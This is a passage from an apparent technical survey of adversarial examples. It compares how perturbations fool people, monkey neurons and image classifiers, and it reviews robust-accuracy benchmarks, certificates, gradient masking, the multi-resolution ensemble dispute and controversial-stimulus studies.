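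The reply makes a convincing case that people and machines agreed little. People seem to have used colour and rough shape to rule out labels, while the network assigned one label out of a thousand with over 99% confidence. But most of this dispute concerns pictures that show nothing in particular, and someone who picks "volcano" for an orange curve has not mistaken it for a volcano. Zhou and Firestone similarly note that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. They also doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the famous altered panda image. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a small change can make people misread a photograph.

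### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues returned to photographs, removed the time limit and reduced the maximum change to each pixel to 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255. When asked what such a picture shows, people name the object, so the researchers put two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Because both versions show the same object, it can't determine the choice, and a much fainter effect of the alterations could be detected.

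They ran the test in three forms, each of which rules out a different alternative explanation:

- **More or less like itself (389 people).** Both pictures showed a cat, one altered to look more like a cat to the networks and the other to look less like one. The question is natural, but the attack might only have sharpened one picture and blurred the other.
- **Attack or mirror image (396 people).** One picture of some other object carried a change towards "cat", and the other carried the same change flipped left to right. The two changes are equally large, but people might have chosen whichever picture looked more distorted. A separate check found that the attacked pictures did look more distorted, but that this did not explain people's choices.
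- **Two targets (389 people).** One picture carried a change towards "cat" and the other a change towards "truck". People chose the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. A preference for sharper or more distorted pictures would give the same answer to both questions, but people's answers changed with the question. The weakness is that the questions can seem absurd, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

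Averaged over the four budgets, people chose the picture the networks predicted about 4 percentage points more often than chance in the first experiment and about 6 points more often in each of the other two. The bias grew with the budget but was already reliable at 2 steps out of 255. At that budget, people in the third experiment made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network that had played no part in the search made it 85.3% of the time.

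To compare those two figures, suppose the perturbation determines some share of the choices and the rest are coin tosses. Then 52% means that the perturbation determined 4% of people's choices, and 85.3% means that it determined about 71% of the network's.

People made few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues showed them a single altered picture and asked what it was, even at the largest perturbation budget. People do pick up some of the patterns that fool networks, but in ordinary viewing those patterns rarely stop them from recognizing the object.

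The choice of substitute also affected the results. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from a convolutional network, which builds its answer from small patches of the picture, with perturbations from a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts directly. When people saw the two side by side, they more often said the self-attention network's picture looked more like the target. That network's perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely.

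### Using robust networks to guide the search

Those experiments used mostly ordinary networks as substitutes. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks and had far more success. They reasoned that an attack on a robust network can't rely on faint patterns the network has learned to ignore, so it has to change something more substantial, which people might notice too.

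Researchers showed 119 people pictures for 200 milliseconds each, with no masking pattern afterwards, and asked them to choose among nine categories, including dog, bird, crab and insect. They estimated how often each person answered at random and corrected for it. When changes to the picture were limited to an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the changes were designed to make people see a particular new category, people chose it about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance.

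To judge how small that budget is, it helps to convert it to an average change per value. The pictures were 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1. If the change were spread evenly, each value would move by

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.077 \approx \frac{20}{255}.$$

Real perturbations are uneven, so some parts of a picture change more than this and others less. The same budget could turn 300 pixels, a square about 17 pixels across, from black to white. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a change of 30 is far smaller than the difference between them. But it is ten times the budget of 3 that Gaziv and colleagues used to train their most effective guide network, and changes of this size are usually easy to see.

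However, the size of the change does not explain the result. When an ordinary network guided the search with the same budget, people's answers hardly changed. Blending in part of a photograph from the target category, within the same budget, didn't work either. The table shows the budgets of the three perturbation studies on a common scale.

| Study | Networks guiding the search | Change per value, out of 255 | Viewing time | Effect on people |
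|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten ordinary networks with a model of the retina | Up to 32 | 63–71 ms | More errors than with a flipped perturbation |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Ordinary networks | Up to 2 | Unlimited | 52% of choices followed the attack, against 50% by chance |
| Gaziv and colleagues | One ordinary network | About 20 on average | 200 ms | Very few changed answers |
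| Gaziv and colleagues | One adversarially trained network | About 20 on average | 200 ms | About 90% of answers left the original category |

Gaziv and colleagues also tested a second robust network, trained in the same way from a different random start. Changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted this network. That comparison probably makes people look more robust than they are, because the guide is much more like another network of its kind than like a human brain. Viewing time made little difference between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the effect does not depend on extremely short displays.

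*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) helps explain why ordinary networks make poor guides. McNeal and Ratan Murty used existing brain scans of people looking at photographs to train models that predict the responses of areas that react strongly to faces, bodies or scenes. Models built on many different networks predicted the scans about equally well, but for most of them, a change to the picture too small for people to see threw the prediction far off. An attack on one ordinary model also tended to fail on the others because it exploited a quirk of that model. Attacks on models built from adversarially trained networks carried over better and changed the picture in meaningful ways. McNeal and Ratan Murty did not test these predictions about brains on new volunteers. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee a good guide either. *Adversarial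 robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues that a robust network need not sort pictures as people do.

### Attacking neurons in monkeys

Experiments on monkeys get closer to a white-box attack because researchers can record activity inside the visual system and use it to improve the search. Guo, Lee and colleagues (*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, 2022) recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing important for recognising objects. The recording at each site captured the activity of a few neighbouring neurons.

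They began with an adversarially trained network as a rough model of the sites and used it to design perturbations that should raise or lower each site's activity. They showed the pictures to the monkey for 100 milliseconds each, recorded the responses and retrained the model on them. The next day they used the retrained model to design new pictures, and they repeated the process over six days of recording. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of the smallest perturbations on the neurons grew 2.7 times. Presumably the neurons had been about as sensitive all along, and the search had become better at finding the changes that affected them.

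To compare neurons with the units of a network, Guo and colleagues divided the response of each recording site or unit to an attack by how much it normally varies from picture to picture. By this measure, the monkey's sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained ones. The gap between the sites and the adversarially trained units could be larger than measured, because the researchers could attack the networks directly but had to use an imperfect model of the neurons to design attacks on them.

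Perturbations with an L2 budget of 1 were so small that people trying to tell whether two pictures were identical were right 51% of the time, against 50% by chance. The monkey's neurons still responded measurably. An average budget of about 4 was enough to make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as to one from its favourite. With a budget of 10, pictures from the least preferred category produced an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for pictures from the favourite category.

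Guo and colleagues suggest two explanations for why perception seems so stable when the responses of the neurons behind it are so easily changed. Perception may be less robust than it appears, or the brain may correct the errors by combining the responses of many neurons or at a later stage of processing.

Later work makes the second explanation more plausible without proving it. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded from about ten sites at a time in three monkeys. They altered pictures to shift the activity of chosen sites while leaving the others nearly undisturbed. One site normally produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second in response to photographs, but averaged 514 when they targeted it. The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals, so the researchers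 suggested that many patterns of activity in this area may correspond to the same perception.

Gaziv and colleagues found that changes too small for people to notice can strongly affect individual neurons in monkeys. But they recorded only a handful of sites in an area with roughly ten million neurons, and they did not test what the monkeys perceived. A network's internal values can also shift a good deal without changing the label it gives, so a strong neural response without a wrong answer does not show a failure of perception.

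### Whether a changed answer is a mistake

Elsayed and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the label people had given the unaltered picture. This assumes the perturbation is too small to change what the picture shows, which is doubtful at the budget they used. Guo and colleagues convert that budget to an L2 size of 48.7 and point out that above about 20, anyone can change people's answers by pasting in another object, much as Tramèr and colleagues turned a goldfinch into a pineapple. The same objection applies to the human study by Gaziv and colleagues, which used a budget of 30.

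One of its control experiments strengthens the objection. The researchers started from random noise and searched for changes that would push it towards each of the nine categories. People chose the intended category 70% of the time, so a budget of 30 is often enough to turn noise into a recognisable animal. When the search draws a bird over a photograph of a dog and people answer "bird", they may be correctly reporting the strongest evidence in the image.

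Elsayed and colleagues ran into the same problem with a picture of a cat that they had altered towards "dog". Most of their altered pictures affected people only in a brief glimpse, but this one had a strong effect even on people who looked for a long time. The picture still shows the cat's long white whiskers and the original outline of its head. The researchers asked whether it is "objectively a dog" or a cat that fools people into seeing a dog. They had no answer, because the altered picture is no longer a photograph of any real animal. They suggested studying tasks with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics questions.

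For pictures, the reference can be the judgement that careful viewers settle on. Many of the extra errors in the brief-display experiment then count as real failures, because the true class was usually obvious on a longer look. The small biases that Veerabadran and colleagues found don't count, because neither choice contradicted what the photograph showed.

It is unclear how to interpret the 90% figure. Gaziv and colleagues scored answers against the original category and tested viewing times only up to 800 milliseconds. If people with unlimited time still saw a bird in an altered picture of a dog, "bird" would be the right answer, and the experiment would have found an efficient way to change what a picture shows. If they went back to seeing a dog, it would have found a serious weakness in human vision.

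If we excuse people for changing their answer to "bird" because the new evidence is really in the image, we must also excuse a robust network that does the same. The usual robust accuracy score would count the network's new answer as wrong, but a human-referenced definition would count it as correct if careful viewers agreed with it.

### Whether people have failures that nobody has found

Researchers disagree about why people seem robust. Stanislav Fort, a machine learning researcher, holds that people have no such failures. Researchers at FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, allow that people may have them, and that they may seem absent only because the brain is hard to search.

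The behavioural results give Fort's view some support. At the budgets where ordinary networks fail almost completely, people in these studies did not regularly misname the object in a photograph when they had time to look. The attacks that did change many answers used large budgets and added visible features of the new category. If this pattern holds for every possible attack, people differ from ordinary networks in kind.

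But the evidence that people are robust comes from weak searches, and better searches have repeatedly found more ways to fool them. With the same budget, replacing an ordinary guide network with a robust one raised the share of changed answers from very few to about 90%. In the monkey, four days of refinement nearly tripled the measured effect. Gaziv and colleagues call their results lower bounds, because their networks only approximate human vision and may miss changes that would work.

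A theoretical argument also suggests that such failures should exist. Veerabadran and colleagues cite other researchers' argument that any classifier with enough input dimensions must have adversarial examples if it makes some mistakes on ordinary corruptions such as random noise. People do make such mistakes. But the argument does not imply that people and networks should fail on the same pictures, so attacks designed for networks could miss most human failures.

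Searching directly for pictures that fool a person would be slow, because a person gives one noisy answer at a time. With a network, an attacker can use a single gradient calculation to find how all 150,528 values in a picture affect the answer. To detect the bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found with their smallest perturbations, 52% against 50%, an experimenter needs about 2,500 choices before the difference reaches two standard errors. Those choices would test only one set of perturbations, and an attack needs many rounds of improvement. NIST's figure of fewer than 1,000 queries for a black-box attack applies to machines, which don't get tired or remember the previous picture.

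A model of one particular person could do much of the searching. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took a step toward this with handwritten digits in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They used networks to generate digits close to the boundary between two classes, such as a shape between a 3 and a 7, and collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. They then trained a network on everyone's answers and fine-tuned a copy for each person. The personal copies predicted each person's answers about 5 percentage points more accurately than the shared network did, and accuracy improved for 241 of the 246 people.

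Wei and colleagues used pairs of these personal models to design digits on which two particular people should disagree. The two people disagreed on these digits more often than on random ones. The digits were ambiguous, so neither person was necessarily wrong, but the experiment suggests that a few hundred answers are enough to build a somewhat better substitute for an individual.

The next step, which Guo and colleagues proposed, would be to repeat their experiment on a monkey's neurons with a person: attack a model of that person, collect their answers, retrain the model and attack again. The experiment would be most informative if the changes allowed to each picture were too small to draw a new object, and if other people judged the pictures without time pressure. If the person's errors kept rising with each round while the judges still saw the original object, people would have blind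 spots much like those of machines. If the errors didn't rise even as the model became very good at predicting the person's answers, that would be better evidence of robustness than any experiment so far, though it still couldn't prove that no picture would fool the person.

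## Measuring how easily image classifiers are fooled

Researchers can run a white-box search on a neural network, which they can't do on a person, and they can repeat it as often as their computing resources allow. But a failed search doesn't show that no bad input exists. Researchers therefore use attacks to set an upper bound on robust accuracy, by finding pictures on which the classifier can be fooled. They set a lower bound with mathematical proofs, called certificates, that it can't be fooled on certain other pictures.

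Suppose a network gets 40 out of 100 test pictures wrong under attack, and a certificate covers 35 of the other 60. Its true robust accuracy is between 35% and 60%, because nobody knows whether a successful attack exists for the remaining 25 pictures.

### Attacks set an upper bound

Attacks give only an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Scores from different attacks are comparable only if the attacks are equally strong, so researchers needed a common test. Most now use AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020.

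AutoAttack runs four attacks on each picture. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step size as they go, one moving away from the correct label and the other towards particular wrong ones. The third looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier choose a different class. The fourth is a black-box attack that tries random changes. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four fail.

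Using several attacks matters because a defence can resist one and fail against another. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, a 2026 paper on face classifiers, includes a network that kept 88.8% accuracy under the black-box attack alone, but 16.9% under the smallest-change attack and 0.9% under each of the gradient attacks. The network classified no picture correctly under all four attacks.

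A set of attacks can still miss failures. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares a new attack with an existing ensemble on a different task, in which the attacker may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Across the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, the new attack succeeded in 455 cases that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble succeeded in 263 that the new attack missed. With either one alone, hundreds of pictures would have been wrongly counted as robust.

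### Certificates set a lower bound

For a plain weighted sum, a certificate takes one line of arithmetic. In the earlier example with 3,072 pixel values, no change within a budget of 8/255 could shift the score by more than 0.96, so any picture whose score is further than that from the point where the answer flips is safe from every attack within the budget. Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers either compute a cautious limit on how far the scores can move or use a method called randomized smoothing. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) treats these two methods and adversarial training as the three established routes to robustness.

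Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier *f* into a new one. The new classifier makes many copies of the picture *x*, adds fresh random noise to each, and returns the label that *f* gives most often. The noise at every pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose *f* labels a noisy copy "cat" with probability *p*, where *p* is above one half. We want to know how far this probability can fall when an attacker changes the picture by δ, which has L2 size *r*.

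Moving the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The worst possible *f* would answer "cat" only on the side of the cloud that the attacker is moving away from, up to a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, proves that no other arrangement loses more.) Only the position along the direction of δ then matters, and the noise in that direction is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation σ. Write Φ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. For "cat" to have probability *p* at the start, the boundary must lie a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ ahead of the picture. The attacker's move brings the picture *r* closer to it, so

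$$\Pr(\text{cat at } x+\delta)\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

"Cat" keeps its majority as long as the right-hand side is above one half, which means as long as the quantity in brackets is positive. The vote therefore can't change within a radius of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, this gives 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

The proof does not depend on how an attacker searches, so it holds against unlimited computing power. For that picture and radius, it provides information-theoretic robustness, except for a small chance of error. Nobody can compute *p* exactly, so developers estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. If *f* answers "cat" on all of 1,000 copies, they can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. If it does so on all of 100,000 copies, the radius rises to about 1.9, an increase of only about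 55% for a hundred times the computation.

The L2 radius of 1.16 also covers less than it seems to. On a picture with 3,072 values, it covers a change of about 5 steps out of 255 at every value. The usual L-infinity budget allows 8 steps, which has an L2 size of 1.74. On a photograph with 150,528 values, the radius covers less than one step at every value. Noise of 0.5 is also heavy when pixel values run only from 0 to 1. It moves the smaller picture by about 28 in L2 size, some 24 times the certified radius, and the classifier has to recognise the object through it.

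A picture that can't be certified may still have no nearby input that fools the network, because the real network is rarely as unfavourable as the worst case in the proof. Even when a certificate guarantees that the network's label stays the same for nearby inputs, the correct label can change, as Tramèr and colleagues found with the proven MNIST defence.

### The best scores in late 2026

*RobustBench* ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary models, which papers on robustness rarely do. The table gives the most robust model for each test. CIFAR-100 has small photographs like CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

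| Test and budget | Robust accuracy of the most robust model | Its accuracy on unaltered pictures | Best ordinary model on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

Under the usual limit on how much an attacker may change each CIFAR-10 picture, an attacker can make the best robust model misclassify about a fifth of the pictures it would otherwise get right. Ordinary training does far worse. Salvatore and colleagues tested an ordinary network that classified 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and none under attack.

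The improvement in robustness comes with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 0.5% of them and the most robust one 6.4%, so the test set attack would need 200 tries on average against the ordinary model and about 16 against the robust one. Part of this gap exists because the best ordinary models have different designs. Bunzel matched each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design and found that the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

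The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 scored 45.8% accuracy under attack. RobustBench lists a 2019 model at 59.53% under AutoAttack, and by 2023 the record was 71.07%. The gain since 2017 is about 25 points, and probably somewhat more, because AutoAttack is a harder test than the 2017 one.

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may be missing later progress. It also omits a better ImageNet result. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model with a billion weights, using pictures from a collection of more than a billion captioned web images. It scored 71.0% under AutoAttack and 83.9% on unaltered pictures. They kept the computation manageable by training mostly on shrunken pictures with a one- or two-step attack, then briefly on full-size pictures with a stronger attack. Although they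 trained the model only against L-infinity changes, it also scored 70.4% against L2 changes of up to 2, about 14 points above the previous best for a model trained that way.

### Whether larger models would close the gap

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more computing power could raise the CIFAR-10 score. They adversarially trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million artificial pictures, made by image generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

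$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow. *E* is the loss that remains however large they become. Better artificial pictures reduce both *B* and *E*, but *E* would stay above zero even if the artificial pictures matched real ones perfectly.

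The formula indicated that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large and datasets that were too small. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder did about 1 point better with the same amount of computation. With more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues set a record of 73.71%, and their network scored 93.68% on unaltered pictures.

The long-range forecast is less encouraging, with robust accuracy rising slowly and then leveling off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The record model used a little over 10²¹, so the forecast extends the curve roughly a billionfold beyond the largest run. The exact figure deserves little confidence, but the conclusion that scale alone is impractical depends only on the first part of that extrapolation.

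To find out why the curve should level off below 100%, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack fooled their best model. Three of them labelled the attacked pictures and then the originals, and GPT-4 labelled the attacked ones. They counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the human judges gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest no longer clearly showed any object of the original class.

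Assuming people would correctly classify all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the level at which the formula predicts networks will stop improving. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the usual test can't be solved, because it penalises a network for detecting that a picture has changed.

This is the same weakness of the constant-in-the-ball definition, now at a budget that many researchers had considered safe for photographs. But the 727 invalid pictures make up only 28% of those that fooled the network. Removing them raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%, which leaves a gap of 17 points.

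The match between the two figures near 90% may also be partly luck. There were only three judges, and all of them worked on the study. They misread at least a tenth of the originals, so roughly 3 of the 10 points people lost had nothing to do with the attack. The attack was also designed to fool a network, not to change what people saw. A search aimed at people might make many more of the pictures invalid, which would lower the ceiling on this test further.

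The CIFAR-10 record has risen by only about 1.5 percentage points since that study, and the scores that Bunzel compiled in 2026 still count invalid pictures as failures. On ImageNet, robust accuracy had not yet levelled off in the large-scale training by Wang, Li and colleagues. It rose from 53.0% to 68.2% under a simpler attack when they used a larger model, far more data and about 50 times the computation. Those experiments let the attack change each pixel by only half as much as on CIFAR-10 and did not test people, so they don't show where a ceiling would lie.

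### Models that connect pictures and words

Many newer systems do not choose from a fixed list of labels. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a picture matches any written description. To use it as a classifier, a developer gives it descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and takes the best match. Some models that answer questions about pictures, including LLaVA, use the part of CLIP that processes images.

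Training on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures did not make CLIP robust. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that it classified 76.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly, but none when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range. They then trained a version from scratch on attacked web pictures, which classified 74.8% of unaltered pictures and 60.0% of attacked ones correctly. The best earlier version, which other researchers made by briefly retraining the original CLIP on attacked ImageNet pictures, scored 42.5% under attack.

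On other image collections, the robust version's accuracy fell by varying amounts under attack. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, it fell from 91.3% to 81.5%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers often mislabel them, it fell from 46.1% to 21.6%.

The same team also adversarially trained LLaVA to answer questions about pictures, starting from their robust CLIP. When they attacked this model, written words began to appear in the altered pictures. Words are a known way to mislead such systems, but a person can see them, so these attacks are more like the changes that Gaziv and colleagues produced with robust networks than the invisible patterns that fool ordinary networks.

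In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues found a further problem in CLIP. A natural photograph of a cat typically gets a similarity score of about 0.3 with a general description of a cat. Starting from random noise, they could find pictures that scored at least 0.6 with "a photo of a cat", even though these pictures had little in common with natural ones. These figures describe CLIP and systems built on it, not the much larger commercial models of 2026.

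### How a weak attack makes a defence look strong

All these robust scores depend on the attack having worked properly. The most common reason it doesn't is gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer points towards the nearest bad inputs even though they still exist. The classifier described earlier, which hides its probabilities, is a simple example. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) describes three ways a gradient can become useless. It may be missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds its inputs; it may change between runs because the defence adds randomness; or it may become too small or too large for the attack to use.

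Developers often mask gradients without meaning to, then mistake an attack's failure for robustness. According to *MUTEN* (2021), seven of nine defence papers at the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, relied on masked gradients.

A few simple checks can reveal that an attack is missing failures. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step, and an attack that uses gradients should do better than one that doesn't. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should succeed every time, because it can produce any picture. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that an attack on networks that read paper ballots failed this last check. The attack could change every pixel from black to white, yet one network still scored 16%. The correct figure was zero, so the attack must have been missing failures under tighter limits too.

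AutoAttack catches many such cases but not all. RobustBench argues that a standard test can be accurate for most models if the leaderboard restricts which defences it accepts. The leaderboard also accepts adaptive attacks, which researchers design for one particular defence, and tries to show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

Some developers now build adaptive attacks against their own defences. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a defence in which a tiny change to the picture can abruptly change the network's internal state. Standard gradient attacks would fail for that reason alone, so Wang also attacks several smoother stand-ins for the network and tests the resulting pictures on the defence. This is better evidence than AutoAttack on its own, though a developer has less incentive than an outsider to find an attack that works.

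### The dispute over the multi-resolution ensemble

A dispute that began in 2024 shows how hard it can be to get these measurements right. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence inspired partly by human vision. It makes copies of the picture at several resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and feeds all of them to one network. Several layers make their own predictions, which a rule called CrossMax combines. CrossMax rescales the scores so that one very confident layer can't dominate, then gives each class its third-highest score across the layers, so that one or two fooled layers can't decide the answer.

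Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. As further evidence, they started from a blank picture and searched for changes that would make the classifier label it "cat". The resulting picture had features a person would recognise as a cat's. Earlier robust networks had also produced recognisable features, whereas ordinary networks usually produce meaningless patterns.

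In November 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr reported an adaptive attack that reduced the defence's accuracy to nearly zero. Fort could not reproduce the result, and in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) he traced the difference to a bug. The attack ran in rounds, and each round could change the picture by at most 8/255, but every round after the first started from the previous round's output instead of the original picture. The total change reached about 16/255 after two rounds and 24/255 after three, and could reach 160/255 after twenty. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake within days.

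They then corrected the attack and began working with a second team that had been testing the same defence. The table shows the results of the corrected attacks, all within 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, aimed at a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
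| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from the two teams' attacks combined | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Most of the apparent robustness came from masked gradients. CrossMax hid the direction an attack needs to follow, and the random noise changed the gradient from one run to the next. Zhang and colleagues also ran a check that would have exposed the weak evaluation. They rebuilt the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have a bad input nearby, then ran the original attack, which found one only 60% of the time. They used just 100 test pictures for each dataset, so the final scores could be off by several points, but not by enough to support the original claims.

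Fort maintained that the defence was still meaningfully robust. His attack, when kept within the correct budget, left more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. This is compatible with the 13.6% because Fort tested a stronger version of the defence, which combined all 54 layers of the network, and he called his figure preliminary. Even if his figure holds, it is less than half of the 48% first reported.

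He also questioned whether every successful attack showed a failure by the network. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two pictures that his attack had altered by at most 8/255. The network had changed its answer from "house" to "road" on one and from "sea" to "mountain" on the other. When given a short list of classes, most of the audience chose the network's new labels.

Two hand-picked pictures and a short list of answers are weak evidence, especially without a separate group of people judging the originals. The 727 invalid pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues found are much stronger evidence for the same point. Zhang and colleagues saw recognisable features of the new class in only some of their own altered pictures, and neither side counted how often a person would have agreed with the network. This defence would therefore score higher than 11% or 14% if measured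 against human judgement, but nobody can say by how much.

The corrected attack saves its altered pictures to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original pictures and defence to guard against another bug. Researchers could also show the saved pictures to human judges to find out how many of the network's changed answers were mistakes.

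## Testing whether robust classifiers agree with people

Robust accuracy measures a classifier only on pictures very close to test photographs. Under the usual ImageNet perturbation limit of 4/255, each of a photograph's 150,528 colour values can take at most nine of its 256 settings, so the allowed pictures around it make up fewer than one in 10²¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ of all possible pictures. Adversarial training doesn't directly train a network's answers outside such regions. People can recognise objects in many of the pictures there, so a classifier could have high robust accuracy and still disagree with people about them.

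### Pictures on which two models disagree

Ordinary photographs reveal little about whether robust classifiers agree with people, because accurate classifiers label nearly all of them the same way. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed searching for pictures to which two models confidently give different labels. At least one model must be wrong about each such picture. People can judge the finished picture, so this search, unlike an ordinary adversarial attack, needs no perturbation budget and no assumption that the true label stays the same.

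To find a picture that model A labels 7 and model B labels 3, the search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the score

$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(7),\;1-p_A(3),\;p_B(3),\;1-p_B(7)\,\},$$

where $p_A(7)$ is the probability that model A assigns to the picture containing a 7. Taking the minimum means that the score is high only if each model is confident of its own label and also rejects the other's. Golan and colleagues treated a picture as controversial enough if it scored at least 0.75.

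They compared nine MNIST classifiers using ratings from 30 people, and seven CIFAR-10 classifiers using ratings from 60. Participants rated how likely each class was to be present, so they could indicate that a picture showed none of them. When the search looked for pictures on which two ordinary networks disagreed, the results usually looked meaningless. When it looked for disagreements between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one.

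The models that best predicted people's ratings had learned what pictures in each class look like, not only how to tell the classes apart. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained networks came second to a model of this kind, but the difference was not statistically significant on the controversial pictures alone. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did.

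Adversarial training therefore seems to bring networks closer to people. But when Golan and colleagues made images that two robust networks classified differently, people often couldn't recognise anything in them. A network that must choose among ten kinds of object has no correct answer for a meaningless pattern, so these images are weak evidence about where its boundary between cats and horses lies.

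### Setting robust classifiers against each other

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a study from November 2026, searches for images on which two classifiers disagree. It avoids meaningless patterns by searching inside an image generator, BigGAN, which turns a list of numbers into a picture that resembles its ImageNet training photographs. The search adjusts 128 numbers that control the content and two that set the mix of two classes, such as lion and race car. In each round it tries 22 candidates and moves towards those on which the classifiers disagree most. It uses only the classifiers' outputs, so masked gradients can't affect it.

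The researchers used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional and two based on self-attention, which scored between 42.2% and 62.3% under AutoAttack. With six pairs of classifiers and eight object classes, they produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people each judged 168 pictures, and ten people judged each picture. They had no time limit, and for each picture they chose between the two classifiers' labels and said how confident they were.

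| Compared with a participant's answer | Pictures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Those aimed at that classifier | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the nine other participants | The same | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four classifiers | Those aimed at two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust classifiers, on average | All | 67.3% |
| Another participant, on average | All | 81.3% |

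On pictures designed to target them, the classifiers predicted people's choices no better than a coin toss. This was also true for pictures on which all ten participants agreed, and for answers that participants called certain. On a finer score that also takes confidence into account, the two convolutional networks matched people weakly, and the other two showed no statistically significant match.

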